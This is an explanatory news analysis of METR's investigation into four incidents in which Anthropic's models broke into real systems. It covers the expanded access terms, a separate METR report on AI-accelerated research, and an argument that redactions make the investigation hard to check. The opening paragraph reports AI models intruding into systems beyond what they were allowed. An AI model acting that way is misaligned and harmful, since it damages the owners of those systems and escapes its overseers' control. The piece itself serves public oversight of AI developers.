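Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for the investigation of the four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. It announced on 9 September that METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees could share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Access to other periods could help METR determine whether the incidents were part of a wider pattern, a question that was out of scope at OpenAI.

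News coverage up to early November did not mention any published findings from this investigation. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it was about how much AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

The November report shows that investigators can have extensive access and still be unable to publish everything they find. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff, but that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that the redacted material included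 some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. This is a reasonable defence for redacting research methods, but a much weaker one for redacting an investigation of incidents. To judge the result, readers need to know how many transcripts METR searched, how it chose them and how many known incidents its search missed, and this information would be of little use to a competitor.
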